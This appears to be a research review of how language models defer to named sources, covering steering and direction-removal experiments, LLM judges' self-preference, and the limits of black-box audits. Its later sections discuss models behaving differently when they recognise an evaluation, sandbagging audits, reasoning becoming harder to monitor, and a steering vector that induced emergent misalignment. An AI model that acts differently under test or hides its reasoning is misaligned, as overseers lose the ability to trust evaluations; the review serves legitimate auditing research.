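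Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part encodes whether there is any endorsement and the small remainder encodes who made it. They call this an interpretation because they did not remove the shared part alone.

The two kinds of prompt also differ in wording and in where the endorsement appears, so the directions could reflect those differences. Kumar and Chopra addressed this with a separate intervention, the attribution patch. They averaged activations over the words of the endorsement in 800 prompts. If s is the average shift that a source endorsement produces and u is the shift from a user endorsement, then m = (s + u) ÷ 2 is what the two have in common. The patch uses the rest of the difference:

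d = (s − u) − the part of (s − u) that lies along m

Subtracting a positive multiple of d from the activations for a source's endorsement makes them more like those for a user's endorsement, and adding one to the activations for a user's endorsement does the reverse. The prompt text stays the same. One version of the prompt identifies the speaker as "a verified expert source" or "the user" and then quotes the same claim in either case.

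| Model | Extra agreement with sources, unpatched | Source made more like user | User made more like source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20.1 points | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0 points | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 34.0 points | −19.4 | +20.3 |

The patch closed 55% to 61% of the gap between sources and users. It did about as well with two other wordings and with the endorsement in another position. Kumar and Chopra chose the layer and the size of the patch before testing it on 512 new questions. For many of the other experiments, they reported the settings that worked best, which tends to exaggerate effects. The patch is therefore their strongest evidence that models distinguish sources from users internally.

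It is less clear whether the patch changes the speaker's apparent role or its apparent expertise, because the source in these prompts is a verified expert and the user is identified only as a user. Prompts with a verified expert user and an unverified source would separate the two.

### How much removal helped, and where it failed

As a practical correction, Kumar and Chopra removed an authority direction. They fitted it on both correct and wrong endorsements, so that it would not depend on the source being wrong, and first subtracted its small overlap with the assistant direction. The table shows how often models followed a wrong source before and after the removal, on the trivia questions and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense that they did not use for fitting.

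| Model | Trivia | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.7% → 5.2% | 57.3% → 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59.9% → 44.0% | 87.6% → 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 83.4% → 64.0% | 96.2% → 78.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% → 53.3% | 89.0% → 66.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 58.7% → 55.8% | 97.7% → 97.1% |

Removal nearly solved the problem in Qwen3.5. Three other models improved but still followed the wrong source about half the time or more.

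The size of the improvement is uncertain even for a single model. In a related test, Kumar and Chopra excluded the part of the direction connected with emotional tone and removed the rest at different layers. GPT-OSS then followed the wrong trivia source 5% of the time rather than 44%, and OLMo-3.1 did so 12% of the time rather than 64%. The choice of layer may explain much of this difference.

Some of the recoveries are also doubtful. After removal, OLMo-3.1 wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, the year given in the wrong source, and then added the correct year, 1961, in the format used for scoring. The scoring program counted this as a recovery.

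In a more realistic test, the endorsement appeared in a retrieved document, as it might in a search tool. Removing the source direction that Kumar and Chopra had fitted on the inserted notes lowered the rate of wrong answers by 22 to 31 percentage points. In Qwen3.5, the rate fell from 41% to about 10%. In the other three models, more than half of the wrong answers remained.

To check whether removing the direction damaged the models, Kumar and Chopra tested each one on 300 exam questions and 200 school mathematics problems. Accuracy changed by between −4.0 and +0.5 points, and no change was statistically significant. But the intervals are wide enough to allow losses of 6 to 14 points, depending on the model. For Qwen3.5's mathematics score, the interval runs from −13.6 to +5.7. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if each model had answered different questions before and after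 removal. Comparing the results question by question would probably narrow them. Kumar and Chopra did not measure whether the models still benefit from correct sources after removal.

They also compared their approach with contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method, using a direction fitted to examples of sycophancy. This lowered agreement with wrong sources by 3 to 17 points, much less than removing the source direction did. But it lowered agreement with wrong users by at most 2.8 points, so it is a weak test of whether reducing sycophancy also reduces agreement with wrong sources. Removing the user direction provides better evidence because it did reduce agreement with users.

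The method clearly failed on Gemma-4. Removing the authority direction hardly changed the model's answers, even though its activations extended further along that direction as the note sounded more authoritative. The direction reflects the endorsement but does not control how the model responds to it.

OLMo-2 failed differently when sources were compared with users. Removing its assistant direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 70.1 points, more than the 65.9 points from removing its source direction, even though the two directions are almost perpendicular. Kumar and Chopra therefore leave this model out of their causal claim. The angle between two directions is a poor guide to their effects, since these two had similar effects even though nearly parallel directions had different effects in three other models.

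### Why an averaged vector failed elsewhere

Joswin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their medical exam experiment, where a hint says that a physician favours a wrong option. For each question, they took the model's activations with the hint and subtracted its activations without the hint, both at the last position and in the late layer where the answer changes. Adding the resulting vector when the model answered the same question without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the answer changes caused by the hint. Adding the average of these vectors over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector.

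The success of the individual vectors says little about authority. If the researchers added each vector at the position it came from and at full strength, then

h(no hint) + [h(physician) − h(no hint)] = h(physician)

This is activation patching. By that layer, the activation at the last position mostly encodes the letter the model is about to give, so copying that activation should usually reproduce the flip.

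Averaging the vectors across questions would cancel the shift toward a particular letter. Suppose one question has the correct answer A and a hint for B, which shifts the support for (A, B) by (−3, +3). Another has the correct answer B and a hint for A, which shifts it by (+3, −3). Each vector reproduces the change in answer on its own question, but their average is (0, 0).

A second experiment by Joswin and colleagues tests this explanation, and the letter alone does not account for the result. They took the difference between a physician's hint and a first-year student's hint for the same letter, then added the average difference to prompts containing hints from the student or a resident. These prompts already contained the letter, so a general signal to trust the speaker should have been enough to make the model follow the hint. Adding the average difference had a negligible effect.

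In Gemma-2-9B, the physician's average shift had a length of 61.2, against 40.6 to 44.7 for the other ranks, so some trace of the speaker's rank survives averaging. Adding the average at that point does not change the answer, perhaps because the model has already processed the hint. Adding it at an earlier layer, at the words that name the speaker, would test this. Averaging only over questions with the same correct and hinted letters would test for the cancellation.

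The studies also score changes differently. Kumar and Chopra added their averaged authority direction to prompts with no source, which changed between 16% and 59% of correct answers in four models. Their questions had only two options, so a model that abandoned the right answer for any reason gave the wrong one. Joswin and colleagues used four options and counted only changes to the hinted letter. Random directions had almost no effect in Kumar and Chopra's test, so their authority direction does something specific. But because the prompts contained no source, the test cannot show that the direction makes a model trust sources.

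The conflict is therefore smaller than it looks. Joswin and colleagues say their result rules out simple vector-based corrections, but they added vectors at one late position and did not test removal. Results can depend heavily on where researchers read a vector. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), changing only the text and token positions used for fitting moved average steering success between about 20% and 48%.

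In *Who Endorsed It?*, Joswin and another member of that team had also reported success with an averaged vector. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam fitted the vector from correct answers in expert and novice styles, with no speaker named. For example, CRISPR is described as "a genome-editing technology derived from the bacterial immune system" in the expert style and compared to find-and-replace in a Word document in the novice style. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, subtracting the vector, typically in the middle third of the layers, moved accuracy back towards its normal level.

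Because this vector was built without personas or hinted letters, the result suggests that some general representation of expertise affects deference. But the published comparison has no random-vector control and covers only misleading endorsements. On one set of medical questions, a physician's correct endorsement raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model by 38 points, and a misleading one lowered it by 36. At those rates, following physicians' endorsements improves the model's accuracy if they are right more than about 48% of the time. A vector that weakened both effects equally would therefore usually make the model less accurate.

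### A model's preference for its own work

A model that judges texts may show a source preference by favouring those labelled as its own. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this preference from Llama-3.1-8B by steering. The model compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5, with or without labels showing which were its own. Three other models judged the same summaries. A vote for its own summary counted as justified if most of these models agreed, and unjustified otherwise.

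They built one vector by averaging activations and another by training it directly to change the votes. They also retrained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows the share of votes that each method changed. A good correction would have a high figure in the first column and low ones in the others.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for the other model |
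|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, labels shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Trained vector, labels shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Averaged vector, labels hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Trained vector, labels hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A vector that always made the model vote for its rival would score 100%, 100% and 0%. The averaged vectors score close to this, so they mostly reverse the preference and do little to make the judging fairer. DPO corrected half as many unjustified votes as they did but left about nine in ten of the sound votes unchanged. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors are unstable on justified votes and suggest that self-preference may involve several directions.

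The "unjustified" label is also in doubt. People who checked the referees' decisions agreed with only 43.8% of them in these cases. There were only two summaries to choose from, so people sided with Llama's vote for itself more often than not. By their standard, changing 97% of these votes would have introduced more errors than it removed.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that much measured self-preference comes from judges being unsure on hard items. When the researchers corrected for this by comparing each judge with others of similar ability, measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76% on one set of mathematics problems, although a strong signal remained on a set of exam questions. A vector fitted to cases without this correction may therefore represent uncertainty as much as self-preference.

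### Steering only the trusted outlets

Among these studies, only Liao and Cao's includes a steering experiment on named news outlets. They added the direction of their sparse autoencoder's low-credibility feature to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations at layer 20, but only for pages from the four trusted outlets. They compared this with their one-sentence instruction to judge only the article's evidence. The scores are log-odds for articles with red flags.

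| | Unedited | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted outlet | +1.58 | −0.76 | −6.67 |
| Tabloid | −4.21 | −4.21 (not steered) | about −7.3 |
| Gap | 5.79 | 3.44 | 0.65 |
| Reduction in gap | | 41% | 89% |

Liao and Cao never steered the tabloid pages, so the unchanged tabloid score, which they give as one reason for calling the steering selective, is not evidence of selectivity. The gap shrank only because the trusted outlets' scores fell, and anything that made the model more likely to answer No on the trusted outlets' pages would have had the same effect.

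Steering every page could have given a very different result. The gap would have stayed at 5.79 if the tabloids' scores had fallen as far as the trusted outlets', and would have shrunk by 20% if they had fallen half as far. Steering only the trusted outlets' pages also requires a list of those outlets, and a developer with such a list could simply subtract a fixed amount from their scores.

The other evidence for selectivity is that the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing quality. If that figure refers to the steered pages, the steering lowered the score for well-sourced articles under trusted names by 3.2 units, from +4.87 to about +1.7, but lowered the score for articles with red flags by only 2.3.

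With stronger steering, the gap shrank to 0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. Again, this happened because the trusted outlets' scores fell to the tabloids' level, not because the model had become better at judging the articles.

The direction also lowered the scores of four trusted outlets not used to select it, including the Associated Press and NPR, though only 61% as steeply. Its effect therefore isn't limited to the original names, but it may also affect more than trust in outlets. Asking the steered model whether an article cites named sources would help test this, because a direction that just makes the model favour answering No would lower that score too. Removing the direction from every page would be a fairer test of the correction. This would need no list of trusted outlets, since removal subtracts more from pages whose representations extend further along the direction.

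On Liao and Cao's own measures, the prompt did better than steering. It closed more of the gap and more than doubled the effect of sourcing, which steering reduced. They acknowledge that the prompt suppresses the override more, but value steering because researchers can interpret the direction, adjust its strength and apply it without relying on the model to follow instructions. Not relying on instructions could matter, since Khan and colleagues found a similar instruction largely ineffective. The prompt also changes the question from whether the outlet is credible to whether the article's evidence is good. Part of the 89% reduction may therefore come from the model answering a different question, rather than from a change in how it rates the outlet.

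## How can one tell whether an edit corrected the right thing?

Liao and Cao's steering narrowed the gap between trusted outlets and tabloids by lowering the trusted outlets' scores. That is a correction only if the model had trusted those outlets too much. A good edit makes a model less likely to accept bad information from a trusted source without making it less likely to accept good information from that source.

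In a hypothetical example, a model judges 1,000 claims from a trusted source, 800 of them true, before and after each of two possible edits.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Gap | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 800 |
| Edit X | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 590 |
| Edit Y | 93% | 40% | 53 points | 864 |

The two edits cut acceptance of false claims by similar amounts, 35 and 40 points, but only Y makes the model better at telling true claims from false ones. X makes the model more sceptical in general, so it also rejects many more true claims, much as checklists made some models distrust valid statistics too.

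The gap in percentage points can also grow when an edit treats true and false claims identically. For example, subtracting 2.5 from the log-odds of accepting any claim would cut acceptance from 95% to 61% for true claims and from 80% to 25% for false ones, widening the gap from 15 points to 36. Checking the gap in log-odds as well is safer, because a uniform shift leaves it unchanged. That gap is 1.6 before editing, 0.6 after X and 3.0 after Y, so Y is a real improvement and X is worse than it first appears.

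### What a single direction can do

An edit can remove a preference, weaken it for every source, or recalibrate it by correcting how much the model trusts particular sources. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, needs recalibrating on the Daily Mail because it scores that paper 0.42 above the Daily Mirror, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates higher.

A single direction can't do this. Suppose the direction carries the whole preference, so that an outlet's score is

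score = c + k × p

where p is how far the outlet's activations extend along the direction, and c and k are the same for all outlets. Removing a fraction a of the direction turns k × p into k × (1 − a) × p. Removing half of it shrinks the Daily Mail's lead from 0.42 to 0.21, and removing all of it leaves the two papers level. The Mirror comes out ahead only if a exceeds 1, which would also put the National Enquirer above the New York Times. Steering all pages equally leaves the lead at 0.42. Real networks are not this tidy, but Liao and Cao also say that their direction turns the preference off wholesale and does not recalibrate individual outlets. Recalibration needs information about each outlet, which would have to come from training examples or from an edit to what the model associates with that name.

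### Tests for an edit

No single test separates X from Y and also catches damage elsewhere. The table lists the main tests and how the published edits to source preferences have performed on them.

| Test | What a pass rules out | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Random and shuffled directions | Any disturbance of this size would have worked | Kumar and Chopra's directions pass in four of five models |
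| Unseen sources | The edit works only on the names used to build it | Liao and Cao's direction passes, with a weaker effect |
| Other forms of the label | The edit depends on one wording or position | Kumar and Chopra's source direction passes on system messages and retrieved documents |
| Other tasks | The edit works only on the original questions | Kumar and Chopra's direction passes on common-sense questions in four of five models |
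| Sensitivity to content | The model now ignores the evidence | Liao and Cao's steering keeps 75% of it |
| Correct source information | The model has become generally sceptical | Apparently untried |
| General capability | The edit has damaged unrelated skills | Kumar and Chopra found no loss, but used few questions |

Kumar and Chopra suggest, but did not run, an experiment that varies who makes a claim separately from whether the claim is true. They already had suitable prompts, because they fitted the authority direction partly on endorsements of the right answer. Running the edited models on those prompts would provide the missing result.

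*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) audited steering vectors meant to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes. Each of 64 facts appeared in two prompts, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right. The paper tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two scoring methods each. When the user was wrong, steering favoured the correct answer in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of the four, it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right, which suggests that those vectors taught the model to contradict users.

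Whether a model passed also depended on how its answers were scored. Qwen3-14B passed only when Luo and colleagues scored complete answer choices, whereas DeepSeek passed when people rated the models' free-form answers. In those ratings, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often after the edit when the user was mistaken, and no less often when the user was correct. Qwen barely changed.

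Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found a similar problem when correcting sign errors in mathematics. They subtracted a "minus" direction to fix wrongly written minus signs. In Llama-3.3-70B, on one type of matrix problem, this changed 35% of the incorrect minus signs and 95% of the correct ones, but none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction represented the minus sign itself rather than the mistake of writing it in the wrong place. An authority direction could likewise represent trust in a source without distinguishing whether that trust is deserved.

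### What random directions can rule out

Agarwal and colleagues' edit easily passed the usual control, in which random directions of the same size changed only one of 923 signs across all their models. This control can show that an effect comes from the chosen direction, but not that the direction represents what its name suggests.

Kumar and Chopra used more controls than most. Besides random directions, they tested a direction fitted after shuffling the labels on their prompts and another fitted on a plain factual note as long as the original endorsement. Adding the shuffled-label direction left answers at their baseline, and adding the factual-note direction flipped at most 2.9% of them, so the effect doesn't come from the extra text alone.

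Luo and colleagues measured how much one can conclude from such comparisons. They compared a Qwen3-14B vector for resisting users' mistakes with 960 others. They scaled each vector to change the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The next table groups the vectors by their cosine with the original.

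| Cosine with the original vector | Average effect, as a share of the original's |
|---|---|
| about 0 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so comparing a vector with random directions amounts to comparing it with the top row. The original easily outperformed all 320 random directions. But a vector with a cosine of only 0.30 had nearly three-quarters of the original's effect, so many different directions would have passed the same test, perhaps including some that represent something broader.

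A stricter control keeps the same prompt pairs but randomly reverses which prompt in each pair counts as positive. Four of 320 vectors built this way beat the original, so the original failed the threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But these controls are often near-copies of the original. A quarter had cosines with it above 0.5, and all four that beat it were above 0.8. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence against a direction. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with the result so that readers can see how much the controls differed from the original.

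These results come from adding vectors and may not apply to removing directions. In Kumar and Chopra's work, the source and user directions were nearly parallel, but removing one had very different effects from removing the other.

A less specific edit can also have a larger effect. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims in two versions. One version might say that the grass is "definitely purple", and the other that this is "an unverified rumor". They then swapped only the part of the activations along an authority direction between the two versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, this produced 33% of the effect of changing the wording itself, and swapping four directions produced 84%. But sets of directions fitted on shuffled authority labels did at least as well in 66 of 99 attempts, and in all 99 when the researchers used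 two directions. The extra directions affect whether the model follows the prompt or its memory, but that effect doesn't appear to be specific to authority.

### New tasks and unintended transfer

An edit to source deference should carry over to other questions about sources, but ideally not to unrelated behaviour. Shih and colleagues found that it may not carry over even to a similar task. They fitted one direction on questions about colours and another on questions about what objects are made of. On the materials questions, exchanging activations along the materials direction produced 29% of the wording's full effect, against 4% along the colour direction. (Their published figures, 57% and 9%, add together the effects of raising and lowering authority.)

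Kumar and Chopra's authority direction did transfer from trivia to common-sense questions. This may be because both of their tasks use similar endorsement notes and because, for most models, Kumar and Chopra read the activations at the endorsement itself. Shih and colleagues read them at the end of the prompt, where information about the coming answer is also present. Neither study tested this explanation.

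The authority direction also affects conversations that contain no outside source. Kumar and Chopra added it during dialogues in which a user keeps repeating a false premise, and the share in which the model gave up a correct position rose from 39% to 91% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 45% to 63% in Qwen3.5-27B. This suggests that the direction partly represents endorsement by anyone, including the user. Removing it could therefore make a model more resistant to its users, even when they are right.

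### How reliable steering is in general

An average improvement can hide many cases that get worse. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of assistants. For each dataset, they averaged activation differences from 250 examples to get a steering vector, then tested it on 500 others. The average effect was in the intended direction, but about a third of individual answers moved the opposite way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

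Two measurements helped predict which datasets would respond well to steering: how closely the differences from individual examples pointed in the same direction, and how cleanly the two groups of activations separated along the average difference. A developer can calculate both before steering. The study covers only Llama-2-7B chat, now an old model, and only adding vectors. Braun and colleagues aren't sure their results extend to more flexible methods that use projections, and direction removal is a projection.

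Success in one model is also poor evidence of success in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the probabilities from the last layer with those from an earlier one. It raised Llama 1 7B's accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 26% to 32%, but did nothing for several other models and lowered Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 44% to 39%. On another measure of truthfulness, the gain in Llama 1 fell from 23 points to 11 when the researchers corrected an error in the original scoring. None of the three methods targets source preferences, but these mixed results make it less surprising that Kumar and Chopra's method failed on Gemma-4.

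An edit's measured effect can depend as much on the experimental settings as on the model. Kumar and Chopra's results were stable when they reran many of their tests on held-out questions, with 46 of 48 rates within 3.5 points of the reference runs. But in those runs, GPT-OSS-20B followed wrong sources on only 6% to 7% of common-sense questions after the edit, compared with 73% in the main experiment, so the results varied greatly with the experimental set-up.

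### Checking for damage

Kumar and Chopra's capability checks used too few questions to rule out a serious loss. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and each run is treated as a separate sample, the 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy is about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

At 70% accuracy, comparing two runs' overall scores on the larger test's 300 questions gives a margin of about 7 points on the difference. Narrowing it to 2 points would take about 4,000 questions. Comparing the runs question by question needs far fewer questions. If the edit changes whether 5% of the answers are right, the margin with n questions is about 1.96 × √(0.05 ÷ n), so fewer than 500 are enough to reach 2 points.

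Exam scores would miss some of the worst side effects. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a steering vector can do the same. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, then used the average difference between its activations and the original's on the same prompts as the steering vector. When they added this vector to the original model, it gave coherent, harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety tests, where it had given almost none before.

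The vector came from deliberately harmful training, so the result doesn't mean that removing an authority direction would make a model dangerous. But Cao and colleagues also cite work in which even random vectors weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. Kumar and Chopra's checks did not cover refusals, so before using such an edit, a developer would need to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

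### Does knowing the location help?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the idea of editing a fact at the layer where researchers have located it, which also seems a natural place to edit a preference. They used causal tracing to measure how much each layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, contributed to recalling each of 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. They then edited the weights at different layers to make the model state something false, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

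The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Part of the reason is that the editing method achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement, on average, at every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

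They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information stored at others. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a change at one layer can outweigh the others' contributions. This would explain why tracing can correctly locate where a model recalls a fact but still be a poor guide to where to edit it.

In later work, how well tracing identifies the best layers to edit varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that write by filling in hidden words. The rank correlation between the tracing results and the best layers for editing was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

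Agarwal and colleagues found that five models all settled on a plus or minus sign late. Depending on the model and task, 70% to 100% of the errors they could trace peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Yet the same steering method changed between 4% and 93% of the minus signs at error sites in new examples. Phi-4 had the most consistent error location but responded least to steering. About 15 of its layers contributed to the sign, and the sign it chose typically scored far higher than the alternative, so the edit moved the scores without changing the sign.

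*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of AI agents' mistakes, reports more encouraging results for locating where to edit. On a Qwen model, retraining only the layers that the researchers had located corrected the mistakes almost as well as ordinary retraining, did less damage to other behaviour, and used 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million. But two rules for predicting when this would work failed on other model families.

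A small trial may be a better guide to an edit's effects than location. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that a model's response to weak steering predicted the effects of stronger steering much better than location did. Kumar and Chopra also chose their layers partly by trial. In OLMo-3.1-32B, they fitted the authority direction at layer 5, but adding or removing it had the largest effect at layer 15.

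Liao and Cao located the effect of outlet names at layers 19 to 21 and steered at layer 20. That was a sensible place to start, but their results don't show whether another layer would have worked better. A developer could try a weak edit at several layers, test each one on true and false reports from the same outlets, and choose the layer where the edit best separates the true reports from the false ones.

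## What can an audit without access to a model's internals establish?

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can show that a source label changes them, and by how much. For example, the auditor can send the same report hundreds of times, attributing it at random to either Reuters or The Sun. If the answers for the two labels differ by more than chance would explain, the label must have caused the difference.

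This design works better on language models than on people. A person who has judged a report under one name will remember it when they see it under another. Separate requests to a model normally share no memory, so the auditor can test every report under both names.

The test also works on closed models. *Source Preference in the Wild* ran label swaps on GPT-5.4-nano. *Authority Bias in Language Models* tested three closed models without access to their internals and found that GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often deferred to a "verified source", while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did.

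An audit can separate some explanations by varying a second factor. For example, adding prices to listings suggested that shopping agents had been guessing prices from the shop's name. Similarly, Gemma-4 gave a wrong answer about 13% of the time when a note tentatively endorsed that answer and 67% of the time when the note cited a verified source, so its deference depends on the authority claimed in the note, not just on the note's presence.

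Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning access to the model without its internals. This access protects trade secrets, lets auditors run one standard test on very different systems, and produces evidence that is definitely about the system itself. They acknowledge that it has blind spots and isn't always enough.

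### Four invented models

Four simple invented models show where output tests stop. Each gives the log-odds of accepting a report.

Model A adds a source score to a content score. The source score is +2 for a trusted source and −2 for a distrusted one, and the content score is +1.5 for good evidence and −1.5 for weak evidence. Model B follows the same rule for trusted sources but ignores the content of anything from a distrusted source.

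| Report | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source, good evidence | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Trusted source, weak evidence | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Distrusted source, good evidence | −0.5 | −2 |
| Distrusted source, weak evidence | −3.5 | −2 |

Swapping the source labels and averaging over reports with good and weak evidence gives a gap of 4 units in both model A and model B, so this test can't distinguish them. An audit can distinguish them by testing each label with each quality of evidence. In A, good evidence adds 3 units under either label, while in B it adds 3 units under a trusted label and nothing under a distrusted one. Strong enough evidence can therefore make up for a distrusted label in A, but never in B.

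Liao and Cao ran this test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that good sourcing added almost the same amount under trusted and tabloid names, so the model resembles A. They single out the National Enquirer because its pages stayed below zero even with well-sourced articles. An additive model gives the same result whenever a source starts far enough below zero, so this isn't evidence for B.

Model C follows A's rule on every topic except vaccines, where it rejects anything from a distrusted source. An audit that uses only articles about reservoirs and railways can't find the exception. Real preferences can depend on the topic this much, as the results for the New England Journal of Medicine did in tests by Khan and colleagues. Access to activations wouldn't automatically expose C either, since its activations on railway articles could be the same as A's.

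Model D gives the same output as A on every prompt, but it computes the source score twice, in separate parts of the network. The last step uses the first result if it is available and the second otherwise. Removing A's only route cuts the gap between sources from 4 units to 0, while removing one of D's routes leaves it at 4. Because the models' outputs are identical before the edit, a developer cannot tell from output tests that the edit will fail on D.

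### What a clean result rules out

An auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but can't prove that it never happens. Suppose the failure is accepting a trusted outlet's report when an official record flatly contradicts it, and 300 independent tests turn up no cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

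(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. This gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. An assistant that handled a million such reports at that rate would get 10,000 of them wrong. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure.

The bound also applies only to cases like those in the sample. If the 300 tests cover ten topics equally, each topic has 30 tests and a bound of about 10%. A topic with no tests, like vaccines in model C, has no bound.

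The tests must also be independent. If the auditor uses six articles 50 times each, and each article always gives the same result, the 300 tests count as only six independent tests and the exact bound is 39%. This is a realistic concern because Liao and Cao's main experiments used six articles.

Small average effects are even harder to rule out. If a model accepts about half of all reports, an auditor needs roughly 19,200 answers under each label to measure the difference between labels to within one percentage point. Testing both labels on the same reports can reduce that number.

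The outcome of a small audit therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the starting assumption is that labels have no effect, a developer passes when the test is too small to detect one. If the assumption is that labels have an effect of more than two points, the developer does not pass, because the same test is too small to rule out an effect of that size.

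### Tests that differ from real use

These calculations assume that a model responds to a test as it would to any other request. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) notes that advanced models can behave differently during evaluations. In the paper's exercise, auditors misjudged most of the models even with access to internals. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also lists awareness of evaluation among the limits of current outside testing.

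A label swap may be easy to recognise, because two near-identical articles under different newspaper names rarely appear together in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and ignores the labels in those. Then

measured effect = (1 − r) × effect in real use

If r is 80%, a 20-point preference looks like 4 points. A model that overcorrects when it recognises a test could appear to have the opposite preference. The main label-swap studies do not appear to report r, so this distortion could affect any of their results for current models.

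An auditor can make a test harder for the model to recognize by replaying real search results and showing only one version of each item per request. The auditor can also run an artificial and a natural version of the same test. If the preference is much weaker in the artificial version, the model may have recognized it as a test, though the two versions may differ in other ways.

Checking the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

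The model may also change after the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. *Source Preference in the Wild* found that, of two models from the same company, GPT-5.4-nano selected eBay products 18 points less often than matched products from an average site, while GPT-5.6-Luna selected them 23 points more often. These are separate products, not versions of one, but an auditor who expected the company's next model to behave like its last would have got the direction of the preference wrong.

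If a company replaces a model without changing its name, an auditor may not know. Repeating the same label swaps on a schedule would reveal a large change. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in how often a model picks the preferred label takes about 350 answers in each round. Keeping some of the test items secret makes it harder for a developer to correct only the answers being tested.

### Seeing probabilities or only text

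An auditor who sees only text can miss the difference between models A and B. If each model always gives its more probable answer, both accept the two reports from the trusted source and reject the two from the distrusted one, so their text is identical. But A assigns a 38% probability to accepting a well-evidenced report from the distrusted source, while B assigns 12%.

An auditor can estimate those probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, provided that the model's answers vary. Detecting a change takes many answers when the model is nearly certain. Suppose changing the name lowers the log-odds of Yes from 5.8 to 4.8, which lowers its probability from 99.7% to 99.2%. An auditor with access to probabilities can measure this change with one request per name, while an auditor with only text needs about 3,300 answers under each name for an 80% chance of detecting it.

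Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access to output probabilities as grey-box, between black-box access and full access to internals. They note that probabilities make results less variable but also let outsiders work out a model's size and architecture, which gives companies a reason to withhold the probabilities.

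Probabilities help less when a model reasons before it answers. The reasoning in one run may make the final word almost certain, but another run might reach the opposite answer, so the auditor still has to repeat the whole run.

### Is outside access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors often need access to more than a model's outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The 3 ÷ n bound, for example, assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. Output tests also depend on which prompts the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

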